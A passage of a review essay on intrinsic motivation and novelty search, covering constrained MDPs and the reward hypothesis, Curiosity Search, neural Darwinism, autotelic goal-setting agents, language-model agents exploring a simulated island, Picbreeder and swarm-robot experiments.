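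This leaves open whether a rational individual must have complete preferences, but the argument based on niches still fails because no one can swap grass for grasshoppers.

### A limit on average risk

Hamidi and Deacon's second argument, which is about individual organisms, is stronger. They concede that having many needs does not defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and cold into one drive, as Keramati and Gutkin's does. If the importance of each need depends on the situation, the state can include the situation. But they think a single reward cannot incorporate a limit, such as the "survival budget" within which an animal must keep its risk while gathering food.

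The standard model of such a goal is a constrained MDP. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, defines it as an MDP with several reward functions, r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. The agent must

maximise V(r₀), subject to V(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

where V(r) is the expected discounted total of reward r and θᵢ is a threshold. A self-driving car, for instance, might have to be as fast as possible while meeting a minimum standard of safety.

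An example with invented numbers shows how this can violate Independence. A vole can feed at a poor patch (A), feed at a rich patch where owls hunt (B), or stay in its burrow (C). Each option has a food payoff and a safety value, and the vole must keep its expected safety at 0 or above.

| Option | Expected payoff | Expected safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
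| C | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

A ranks above B because B breaks the limit. According to Independence, A mixed with C should then rank above B mixed with C. But the safety of the burrow brings the second mixture within the limit, and it then ranks higher because it offers more food.

The same numbers violate Continuity. C ranks between A and B, so Continuity requires some lottery between A and B to be exactly as good as C. But A for certain is better than C, and any chance of B, however small, takes the lottery's expected safety below 0 and makes it worse than C, so no lottery between them is exactly as good as C. Bowling and colleagues give their own example for each axiom, but the one for Continuity contains a slip. It treats a history as outside the limit, although their table gives it a positive value and their example for Independence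 treats it as within the limit. Their conclusion is still correct, as the vole's case confirms.

Replacing the limit with a combined reward of payoff + λ × safety doesn't work, because no value of λ makes the vole's best mixture the only optimal choice. That mixture is B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time, which gives a payoff of 2 and an expected safety of exactly 0. Under the combined reward, B is worth 3 − λ and C is worth 2λ. If λ is below 1, the vole should always choose B, and if λ is above 1, it should always choose C. At λ = 1 both are worth 2, so every mixture is equally good, including always choosing B, which has an expected safety of −1.

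Szepesvári shows that this happens in general when only a randomised policy is best. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, so a single reward can at most make the right mixture one of many equally good choices. He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

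Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that no scalar reward can represent a limit on expected risk. They also cite a proof by Miura that several separate Markov rewards can express goals that a single one cannot. Bowling and colleagues accept the proof and add that such goals violate at least one of the axioms.

### A limit on each life

The remaining question is whether animals have goals of this form. Hamidi and Deacon think so because temperature, acidity and similar quantities have lethal limits. But a lethal limit applies to each actual life, not to an average over possible lives. For example, the fact that a vole might have stayed in its burrow doesn't make it any safer once an owl has caught it.

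If the limit applies to each life, the reversal disappears. Suppose feeding at the rich patch means certain death, which ends all further reward, and that A has a value of 1, C a value of 0 and death a value of −1. Half A and half C is then worth 0.5, and half B and half C is worth −0.5, so the mixture with A is still better. Other values would give the same result, because mixing in C adds the same amount to both sides. The Markov Reward Theorem allows for this, because the discount can be 0 on the step when the vole dies.

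The danger at a real feeding site is usually a chance of death. If the rich patch kills one visitor in ten and gives the rest 3 units of food, its value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (the value of death). If death is valued at −10, the patch is worth 1.7, and the vole should take the risk. If death is valued at −30, the patch is worth −0.3, and the vole should go to the poor patch. The value assigned to death replaces the budget, and in both cases mixing the two options with C would not change their order.

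Survival could be given absolute priority, to answer the objection that this lets a large enough meal justify almost any risk, but the vole would still have to compare its chances of being killed by an owl and of starving. If it gave absolute priority to safety from owls alone, it would never leave its burrow and would starve. Its overall chance of survival, counting both kinds of death, is a single number.

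Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of the world instead of all carrying one signal. They mention artificial agents with several competing "selves", which did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. These findings concern how a brain or a program might best be organised. Its preferences could still fit a single scale, just as a company can keep separate accounts for each department and still aim at total profit.

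Limits on averages have a further oddity when they apply to one individual. Bowling and colleagues suggest that what is best after some history shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. The vole breaks this rule. If it tosses a coin between B and C and the coin sends it out to feed, it goes to B, which is acceptable only because it might have stayed in its burrow. If it had been certain from the start that it would go out to feed, it would have chosen A.

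For a group, that other half can actually exist. A manager with 100 robots could send 50 to a dangerous site and keep 50 somewhere safe, and the fleet's average safety would then be 0.5 in fact, not just in expectation. A limit on the average makes sense for her. But the outcome she cares about is the whole fleet's. She can score each fleet outcome with a single number that counts any breach of the limit as a failure, and then no reversal occurs, although that number can't be computed from any one robot's history.

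## Does the motivation belong to the agent or to the search process?

In novelty search, the pressure to do something new acts on the population, but the individual maze robots do not look for anything new. A robot run alone ten times in the same maze would presumably take the same route each time.

Intrinsic motivation, in the psychologists' sense of doing something for its own sake, belongs to an individual. Novelty search can therefore explain it only if the search leaves individuals inclined to explore, or if a similar process runs inside a single agent. Researchers have tried to connect the two by selecting individuals for varied behaviour within their own lifetimes, by modelling selection among patterns of activity in a single brain, and by building agents that invent their own goals.

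### Variety within one life

The gap matters in practice, as *Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2016) illustrates with an imaginary maze where a robot has to climb stairs to go west, swim to go south and pick locks to go north. Novelty search should eventually fill the whole maze with robots. But a robot that swims is already different from the climbers, so it gains nothing by learning to climb as well. All the skills end up spread across the population, with each robot having only some of them.

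The Curiosity Search algorithm compares a robot with its own past instead of with other robots. Swimming counts as new the first time a robot does it, even if every other robot can already swim.

Stanton and Clune tested the idea on simulated wheeled robots in five mazes that had no goal but had doors of up to four colours. Each colour needed its own output from the robot's neural network, so it stood for a separate skill. A robot's fitness was

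f = t + d

where t is the number of different floor tiles it touched and d is the number of doors it opened. The robots also had a "novelty compass", six sensors that reported how many unvisited tiles lay in each direction. Each method had 25 runs of 2,000 generations, with a population of 125.

For comparison, Stanton and Clune ran two versions of novelty search, one comparing the robots' final positions and the other comparing their whole routes. They also deliberately bred specialists with Target Endpoints, a method that kept the robot stopping closest to each tile.

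In a cross-shaped maze, the members of every population examined covered the whole maze between them, but a typical robot from the final-position version of novelty search explored one branch. In four of the five mazes, even the best explorers from that version covered less than half the floor. Comparing whole routes produced robots that explored significantly more, and Curiosity Search did better still in most of the mazes. Selecting for variety both within a robot's life and across the population worked best, producing robots that covered between 75 and 98 per cent of their maze.

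Curiosity Search's advantage over route-based novelty search almost vanished when Stanton and Clune removed the doors. So the pressure for variety within a robot's lifetime seems to have helped robots combine skills more than it helped them navigate.

When Stanton and Clune moved the best explorers from the cross-shaped maze into the other four, Curiosity Search robots did no better overall than those from route-based novelty search. The specialists from Target Endpoints, which had explored least in the original maze, now explored more than either. The researchers suspect that these robots had evolved to drive in straight lines, which suited the straight corridors near the start of most of the new mazes. If so, a robot can cover a lot of unfamiliar ground without any inclination to explore.

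Unlike a novelty score, the Curiosity Search score depends only on what one robot has done, so a robot with a good enough memory could work it out for itself. But the score, t + d, is also an ordinary fitness function, with a maximum when the robot has touched every tile and opened every door. Stanton and Clune moved the pressure for variety into the individual's life by making variety the objective, and they accept that this objective may suffer from deception like any other.

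Unlike the original maze robots, the resulting robots tend to head for places they have not been, so what they do next depends on their own past. All the robots in the experiment had the compass, but they differed in how strongly selection favoured using it. However, the simulator kept the record of visited tiles, and the designers decided that reaching a new tile counted as novelty. The robots received no reward during their lives and could not learn. Stanton and Clune modestly call the result an abstraction of curiosity.

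### Selection inside one brain

Hamidi and Deacon hope that selection also acts on patterns of brain activity within a lifetime. If it does, the search process is part of the agent, and it makes much less sense to ask which of the two the motivation belongs to.

In neuroscience, the idea dates back at least to 1987, when Gerald Edelman introduced the term "neural Darwinism" for the theory that variation and selection among groups of neurons shape the brain. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes three stages. Specialised groups of neurons form early in development, experience then selects among them by making some connections more efficient, and signalling between groups links the brain's current state with long-term memories. According to *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, the groups compete for stimuli and reward. For example, a baby may have many groups of neurons that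 move its arm in slightly different ways, and those that bring its hand to a toy grow stronger.

Selection of this kind can only choose from what already exists. Evolution also copies what it selects, with small changes, and then selects again. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, therefore place neural Darwinism halfway between ordinary learning and a genuine evolutionary search. *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* raises a related objection to the theory that the brain assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence. Updating explains how a mind chooses among the hypotheses it has, but not where it gets new ones.

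Darwinian neurodynamics is the attempt to add the missing copying. What gets copied is a pattern of activity, and the neurons stay where they are. An earlier model, from Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, used patterns stored in memory networks. The model from Czégel and colleagues uses signals that vary over time, and it works like this:

1. Each of 100 or more networks has 1,000 artificial neurons with fixed, random connections. Only the connections to its single output can change. The output is a wavy signal, and each signal stands for a possible solution to a problem.
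2. The model scores every signal by how good its solution is.
3. Each network compares its signal with those of its immediate neighbours, in a row or on a grid.
4. If a neighbour has a better signal, the neighbour with the best one acts as teacher, and the network adjusts its output connections until it produces nearly the same signal.
5. The copy is never perfect, and the researchers can add noise. These errors serve as mutations, and the cycle repeats.

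A good signal spreads from network to network as a successful gene spreads through a population, and the signal it replaces disappears.

One test was the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The height of the signal at ten moments determined the order in which to visit ten Hungarian cities. In the run that Czégel and colleagues show, a row of 100 networks found the best of roughly 2¹⁸ routes after 11 generations. By then the model had produced about 1,200 signals, far fewer than the number of routes. This was a single run on a small problem, and the researchers did not aim to compete with specialised methods.

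They also used artificial problems in which the value of each part of a solution depends on several other parts, so that improving one part often spoils another. The solutions were strings of 20 binary digits. To compare progress across problems, they measured

I = −log₂ q

where q is the fraction of all possible strings that score at least as well as the one found. A string that only one in 1,024 can match has a value of 10 bits. This figure rose in jumps as rare improvements appeared and spread. Above a certain level of noise, though, the process suddenly lost what it had found, because copying errors accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Weakening selection caused only a gradual decline.

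The "novelty" in the paper's title comes from copying errors, while selection favours the higher score. Czégel and colleagues say that evolution, like reinforcement learning, gets all its information about the environment through a single number. They suggest that if brains do this, the reward system in the striatum might supply the number. Their model is therefore a reward-driven search with a population inside one brain. It contains what Hamidi and Deacon call the optimising engine of adaptation but not the engine that generates diversity without an objective.

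The copying mechanism doesn't seem to require that kind of score. A modeller could make a network teach its neighbours when its signal was unusual, although each successful lesson would make the signal less unusual. Czégel and colleagues did not try this, but they mention ways of maintaining a diverse set of solutions as future work.

The evidence that real brains work this way is weak. Czégel and colleagues treat it as an open question whether patterns copy themselves between neural circuits, and say nobody knows in advance what in the brain would correspond to copying, selection or inherited variation. They show that networks can copy patterns if the training rule continuously supplies the difference between the learner's output and the teacher's. That makes the hypothesis coherent and possibly worth testing, but so far the mechanism it offers Hamidi and Deacon is only a possibility.

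Even if such a process existed, it would not amount to curiosity. A person could try out thousands of action plans in her head while sitting still, with no wish to see anything new. The individual patterns, like the maze robots, would have no wishes either. An inner search could explain how someone comes up with new ideas, but not why she goes looking for them.

### Goals that the agent invents

A more direct approach lets the agent choose what to attempt. Schmidhuber's POWERPLAY, from 2013, repeatedly searches for the simplest problem that its current solver cannot solve and trains the solver on it. In intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes, developed by Sébastien Forestier, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others, an agent generates goals, selects among them and practises them. Researchers call agents that set their own goals "autotelic".

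An agent that can set any goal needs some way of rejecting pointless ones. Otherwise it could choose to stay where it is and succeed every time. A common solution is to use learning progress, which means preferring goals on which the agent is improving. Suppose a robot arm can set itself the goal of building a tower of any height, and its success rates over two periods of practice are as follows (the numbers are invented).

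| Goal | Earlier success rate | Later success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Five blocks | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Fifty blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot practises five-block towers, though nobody told it to, and will move on once it has mastered them. But a designer chose learning progress as the number that ranks its goals, and the robot usually needs a second number that measures whether it has reached the goal it picked. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) argues that the whole family of methods, including POWERPLAY and POET, produces varied behaviour without a fixed task but still relies on an engineered signal or generator to define what counts as progress.

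The five-block tower is still the robot's own choice. Evolution may have given a person her taste for projects at the edge of her ability, but she still chooses the projects herself. Unlike her taste, the robot's preference is a single fixed formula that experience cannot change.

"Autotelic" also has an older meaning in the study of play, where it describes an activity that someone pursues for its own sake. Choosing a goal doesn't imply pursuing it for its own sake. A freelance photographer, for example, may choose all her own subjects and take every picture for the money. An agent that sets its own goals has therefore shown only that it is autotelic in the newer sense.

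### Language models without a task

An agent built on a large language model can run without the engineered signal. A model trained on human text, and usually trained further to be helpful, can describe goals in words and try to pursue them. Several recent studies examine what such a model does when nobody gives it a task.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent from Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. They gave it tools to list, read and write files, and a file for long-term memory. In each run, the agent had to propose a task, unless a user supplied one, and then solve it. They also encouraged it in its instructions to be curious and explore its surroundings.

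The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them unimaginatively. Over many runs without user input, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that tested for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that these exercises are common in the text such models are trained on. The agent did not look through the files around it unless the instructions encouraged this, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it was likely to propose it again. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent complied in the next run, but it did not save the advice and soon lost it.

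All this looks much more like continuing familiar text than like curiosity. But Nachkov and colleagues describe what they saw without measuring it, and they tested one small model that had probably never been trained to invent tasks. Larger models in a richer setting might behave differently.

Cloos and colleagues tried such a setting by connecting Claude Code, a coding assistant made by Anthropic, to a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. The first message it received was the single word "Begin". Every hour, the island reset and the agent lost everything except the files it had written. Thirteen agents, all running the model Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there.

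None of the agents settled into doing one thing forever. They climbed, built towers, laid out pictures with the cubes and staged versions of basketball and bowling. Agent 12 made a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures each time to choose a new shape. Agent 10 celebrated a run of 50 juggling catches, then worked out that the cube had never really been in flight, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with classic descriptions of play, which mention self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals the player isn't strongly attached to.

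The agents also learned useful things. Afterwards, the researchers gave each one an hour to build as many five-block towers as it could. The island starts with enough cubes for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of 13 newcomers. Erasing every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes cut its towers from six to two, but its scores on three other tasks did not change significantly. Six agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known.

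### Whose curiosity?

Cloos and colleagues gave each agent a file called SOUL.md, which described it as a naturally curious agent that got bored easily and loved exploring. To test whether this file explained the agents' activity, they ran five more agents without it and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the file was not the main cause, although five runs could miss a moderate effect.

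However, some of the agents' persistence came from outside, because an automatic message prompted each agent to continue whenever it stopped. Agents sometimes refused by replying with a single full stop and doing nothing. But the experiment cannot show how long they would have kept going without the messages.

The agents' behavior varied greatly with the model. Given the same file and full instructions, five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. Any drive to explore the island therefore seems to depend heavily on how a company trained its model, or perhaps on the assistant software around it, which also differed.

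Another possibility is that the agents imitate people. Bowling, Christmas trees, constellations and a memorial to a lost ring are what one would expect from a system that had read countless stories and was now writing one about a castaway. Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples cannot explain everything, because the island was new and the agents discovered facts about it that improved their later performance. That answers the charge that the agents only repeat what they have read, but it does not show that their interest in the facts is more than an imitation of human interest, since an agent imitating that interest could still discover new facts.

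Someone who takes up an activity by imitation may still have their own motive for it. Children learn many games by copying, and the birdwatcher may eventually go out when his friend is away. Whether the motive is their own depends on what now sustains the activity, and Cloos and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism behind it.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents are not curious at all. The model's connection strengths stay fixed while it works, so in their view it only draws different samples from the same distribution. Their paper offers a definition and no experiments. To count as curious, an agent must

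- predict how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improve those predictions from what it observes,
- choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and
- keep what it has learned after the text it was working from has gone.

For open-ended curiosity, it must also decide for itself what to investigate.

In their example, an agent studying a new material is curious if it picks the experiment most likely to tell its hypotheses apart and uses the result in later experiments, but not if it just invents many hypotheses and tests them in any order.

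A language model's predictions improve when it has more observations in its context, so one could object that it does learn as it works. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this improvement may satisfy the first two conditions, but answer that it does not make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that it disappears when the text no longer fits in the context.

The island agents seem to come closer to having their own motivation than this allows. Their notes survived every hourly reset, and erasing a note removed the skill. After finding that mid-jump throws went higher, one agent reasoned that a throw made while falling should go less high, and confirmed this by trying it. The agent seems to have chosen that throw for what it would reveal. But one well-chosen experiment does not show that expected learning generally guided what the agents did.

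Amayuelas and colleagues are more cautious in detail than in their headline claim. Where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. Their definition also assumes one theory of curiosity, in which an agent is guided by expected improvement in its predictions. This is close to a reward for learning progress, and such an agent could meet all four basic conditions while following a formula that its designer fixed permanently.

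### Telling an agent's own drive from a borrowed one

A drive that belongs to an agent should survive the removal of outside reward. Psychologists test this in people by watching what they do after a task ends, and the island experiment is roughly the same test for machines. A stricter version would leave out the messages asking the agent to continue and make stopping as easy as carrying on. Even then, the model's training may have rewarded it for keeping busy. But past praise and punishment also shaped adults' habits, and the test concerns what keeps the behaviour going now.

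The drive should also affect what the agent chooses, not only how it describes its choices. This matters especially for language models, which can write "I'm curious" as easily as anything else. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the most informative one. The preference should disappear when the experimenter disables whatever is supposed to produce it. A more demanding test would attach a penalty to the informative action, as in the experiments where rats crossed an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar places. By this standard, the original maze robots would show no drive, while Curiosity Search robots might show a weak one if they steered towards unvisited tiles and stopped doing so when someone switched off the compass.

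Finally, the drive should not be a fixed term that a designer has set. Animals inherit their tastes too, so it is reasonable to require only that the agent's own experience can change what it seeks as well as what it knows. A robot that ranks goals by learning progress fails this test because its goals change but its ranking rule does not. The island agents could change only through their notes, because they could not edit SOUL.md, which described their character, and their model did not change during the run.

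Those notes may have changed what the agents sought. The 13 agents began in the same state and ended with different habits, and agent 12 spent most of its time drawing. It may have acquired a taste for drawing. But it had also recorded, wrongly, that jumping was useless and climbing a dead end, and it never got onto a platform, so it may have drawn because it believed there was little else to do. The false belief may not be the whole explanation, since agent 9 could climb and still spent the second half of its time laying out patterns. Cloos and colleagues could test this by erasing the mistaken note, as they did with a different false belief in another agent's files, and seeing whether agent 12 keeps drawing once it knows it can climb.

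## Does searching for novelty produce competence?

An agent can keep doing new things without getting better at anything. Novelty search produced skilled robots in the maze and walking tasks, but the maze walls and the physics of walking made it hard to do something new without some skill. If searching for novelty led mostly to useless variety elsewhere, it could hardly explain how living things adapt.

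### Pictures that nobody aimed for

One of the best-known pictures on Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures, is a skull. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who selected them could not have known they would lead to a skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's algorithm could find such pictures when they were set as targets.

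Each Picbreeder picture comes from a small network, evolved with NEAT, that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness. Woolley and Stanley chose six published pictures as targets and replaced the human visitor with a fitness function that measured how closely a candidate's pixels matched the target's. They kept Picbreeder's software and most of its settings, but raised the population from 15 to 150. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

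| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reproduced it | Mean generations in those runs | Connections in the original | Mean connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 | – |
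| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 | – |

At 15 pictures a generation, the skull's line of descent involved about 1,100 pictures. Each run with the skull as its target went through 4.5 million pictures without producing it.

Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that a search for resemblance discards a picture's early ancestors because they don't resemble it. A more accurate measure of resemblance would make this problem worse, because it would penalise those ancestors more heavily. They argue that the networks are larger for a similar reason. A search that gains from each small improvement in resemblance adds structure for each part of the picture, and never discovers a general feature, such as symmetry, that would produce many parts at once. The longer runs may also explain some of the difference in size, since they gave NEAT thousands of extra generations to add connections.

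The fitness function worked when Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple picture and left only five connection strengths to evolve. In that test, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. The Warp has a smaller network than the Eye, and a visitor found it in five generations, but no run that aimed at it succeeded. This suggests that network size was not the main obstacle.

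The comparison is still lopsided. Picbreeder's visitors only had to find some appealing picture, whereas each run had to find a particular one that Woolley and Stanley chose after visitors had bred it. The count of 1,100 pictures also leaves out those from lines that never led to a skull. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, but they argue that we should judge an evolutionary process by whether it keeps making good things rather than whether it can repeat one. That standard is fair for a gallery of pictures, but less fair for an engineer who needs a bridge inspected or an animal that needs water.

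The visitors chose pictures that appealed to them, which is different from novelty search because a picture can be new without appealing to anyone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that aiming at a target can fail, but much weaker evidence that selecting for novelty succeeds.

### When there is too much to explore

Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tried novelty search on a deceptive box-pushing task with a much larger space of solutions. They found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness, even though Lehman and Stanley had recommended the method for deceptive problems.

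Experiments with simulated robot swarms help explain such failures. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen gave five robots a single charging station that could hold only one at a time. Fitness depended mainly on how many robots were still alive at the end, and slightly on their average energy.

Selection for fitness came close to the maximum in 10 of 30 runs, and in another 10 it never produced a swarm in which even one robot reliably survived. In some failed runs the robots hardly moved. This saved energy and kept them running slightly longer, but made them less likely to find the charging station.

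Novelty search did much better when the behaviour characterisation consisted of two numbers, the share of robots that survived and the average energy of those still alive. Its best swarms consistently kept four or five robots alive. Gomes and colleagues then added two more numbers, the robots' average speed and their average distance from the charging station. Performance fell significantly, and at most one robot survived in nearly all the kinds of behaviour the search explored. Swarms can fail at many different speeds and distances, and these variations are easier to find than a way to share the charging station.

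A long description does not necessarily harm novelty search. In another task, seven robots had to gather in one place, and Gomes and colleagues described each swarm by 50 or 100 numbers recorded over time. Novelty search with the longest description performed as well as selection for fitness. Robots cannot jump across the arena between measurements, so the numbers were closely related and most combinations could never occur.

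The gathering task also shows how ignoring the goal can help a search. In about 40 per cent of the candidates produced by selection for fitness, the robots did not gather at all, compared with about 10 per cent for novelty search using the robots' distance from their common centre. Novelty search also found swarms that first drove to the walls and then used them to find one another. Going to the walls initially spreads the robots out, so a fitness function that rewards closeness discourages it.

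### Mixing novelty with fitness

If useless variety is the problem, a designer can let fitness influence which novel candidates reproduce. Cuccu and Gomez proposed a weighted sum:

score = (1 − ρ) × fitness + ρ × novelty

The weighted sum rescales fitness and novelty to run from 0 to 1 in the current population, and ρ sets the weight of novelty. Gomes and colleagues report that this sum outperformed either novelty alone or fitness alone on the box-pushing task.

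Gomes and colleagues compared it with their own method, progressive minimal criteria novelty search. This turns the pass mark of minimal criteria novelty search into one that rises:

new threshold = old threshold + S × max(0, v − old threshold)

In the experiment, v was the median fitness of the population and S was 0.25. Candidates below the threshold score nothing, and the others compete on novelty.

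The two methods can favour different parents. Suppose a population has a median fitness of 0.7 and an old threshold of 0.2, so the new threshold is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.325. With ρ at 0.75, the value Gomes and colleagues used, three invented swarms would score as follows.

| Swarm | Fitness | Novelty | Weighted sum | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but poor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 |
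| Fairly good and fairly unusual | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Good but familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum can still select a swarm that performs very badly if its behavior is unusual enough. The rising threshold excludes that swarm, but it may also exclude one whose descendants would perform well.

In the charging task, both mixtures did significantly better than pure novelty search with the four-number description and about as well with the two-number one. They found the same broad range of behaviours as pure novelty search but concentrated more of the search on swarms that survived. Novelty alone was therefore enough with the two-number description, which the designers had based on survival and energy, but the objective was also needed with the less relevant four-number description.

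### What the search does in the long run

*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux et al., 2019) helps to explain this dependence. It argues that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours, meaning that it eventually tries every kind of behaviour about equally often.

Choosing endpoints evenly is very different from trying random networks. Suppose a maze has 100 cells of equal size, and only one random network in 10,000 drives a robot to the farthest cell. Choosing endpoints evenly would reach that cell about once in 100 trials. A programmer cannot choose endpoints directly, because the algorithm can only alter networks and nobody knows beforehand where each one will drive the robot. Novelty search offers an indirect way to do it.

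Sampling evenly does not favour success, however. In the example, 99 trials in 100 would still end outside the farthest cell. If the designer also wanted the robot to arrive quickly, an even spread of endpoints would not favour fast robots. On this account, the search produces competence when competent behaviour takes up a reasonable share of the space it samples.

The long-run account can't fully explain what went wrong with the swarms. If every combination of the four numbers were possible, an even sample would contain the same share of swarms with five survivors as an even sample of the two-number space. The extra numbers hurt the search before it reached the long run, because it had only 400 generations and used them on the variations that were easiest to find. The account describes where a search ends up but not how long it takes to get there, and Doncieux and colleagues checked their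 model against only one classic novelty search experiment.

Even coverage also depends partly on the archive. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, use small mathematical examples to argue that the archive counteracts biases in where the search goes. These biases arise when the distance between behaviours is poorly chosen, or when behaviour responds unevenly to changes in the genome. They also argue that going back to old behaviours is often useful and that the archive can make it possible, whereas the usual explanation is that the archive prevents it.

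Novelty search may also build up evolvability as it spreads out, favouring individuals whose offspring readily behave in new ways. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that it continues to favour them even after it has reached the edges of a limited space of behaviours. But evolvability is competence at producing variety, so a highly evolvable lineage could still be bad at finding food.

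### One robot, three descriptions

How much of the space is useful depends on how the designer describes it. Take a maze robot that drives 5 metres north from the start at (0,0) and then 10 metres east, stopping at (10,5). Suppose the archive contains only this robot, and three new robots arrive:

- Robot A goes 10 metres east first and then 5 metres north, so it reaches the same spot by another route.
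- Robot B follows the old route for 10 metres, then turns north and stops at (5,10).
- Robot C follows the whole of the old route but swerves constantly.

The designer could describe each robot by its endpoint, its path (here, its position every 5 metres), or the average difference in speed between its two wheels. The table gives each new robot's distance from the archived one under each description, with invented figures for the wheels.

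| New robot | Endpoint | Path | Wheel speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new route, same endpoint | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B: new endpoint | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| C: same route, swerving | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the same robots and algorithm, novelty search would select B if the designer records endpoints, A if they record paths, and C if they record wheel speeds.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, proposed that a good description of behavior should treat two genomes as alike when their descendants have similar chances of reaching each level of fitness. Exploring from both would then be redundant, whereas treating genomes with different prospects as alike may discard the one that would have led to higher fitness.

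Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this on a 100 by 100 grid. Each candidate was a point on the grid, and all candidates began in the corner opposite the goal. Novelty search needed 63,440 trials on average. They then "folded" the grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that points on either side of the line with equal prospects counted as the same. The average fell to 27,427 trials.

Folding the grid along the other diagonal also halves the number of distinct behaviours, but it makes the goal and the start count as the same place. With that description, only 6 of 70 runs reached the goal within two million trials. Both descriptions leave out the same amount of detail, so the difference in results comes from which details they leave out.

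In another test, each candidate consisted of four points, only one of which mattered. Recording three of the points caused 21 of 70 runs to fail, and recording all four caused 29. The irrelevant points slowed the search much as the irrelevant numbers did in the charging task.

Judging which details matter is harder in a real maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared recording a robot's endpoint with recording eight positions along its path in three mazes. The endpoint worked better in Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, and the two did about equally well in the hard maze. In a new star-shaped maze, recording the path worked much better. Many robots got stuck in narrow corridors, so robots with very different routes finished in almost the same place. Kistemaker and Whiteson had expected the endpoint to work better in that maze too, and could only suggest why it didn't.

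Their results also suggest another reason, besides NEAT's small starting networks, why Lehman and Stanley could record up to 200 positions in the hard maze without hurting the search much. A robot's positions at different times in that maze were highly correlated, so the longer description may have added little new information.

### Does the description bring back the objective?

To know which genomes have similar prospects, a designer would have to know how fit their descendants will be. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that anyone who knew this would already have solved the problem. They conclude that finding a good description may be as hard as the original task, and that novelty search is "not so different from other optimization methods after all" in its need for prior knowledge. Similarly, *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the diversity novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of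 whoever chooses the description.

However, describing how behaviors differ usually takes less knowledge than specifying a goal. The designer has to know which features matter, but not which values of them are best or in what order the search should reach them. In a maze of 100 cells, recording endpoints works equally well for 100 possible goals. To write a fitness function, the designer has to specify one of those goals, which takes another log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information.

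The size of this difference varies from task to task. In the charging experiment, the successful two-number description used almost the same quantities as the fitness function. The designers withheld only that higher values were better and that survival mattered more than energy. With so few values to explore, a search that tries them all will eventually find the best. Withholding even this little information was useful, since novelty search avoided the traps where selection for fitness got stuck, but the description already contained most of the information that mattered.

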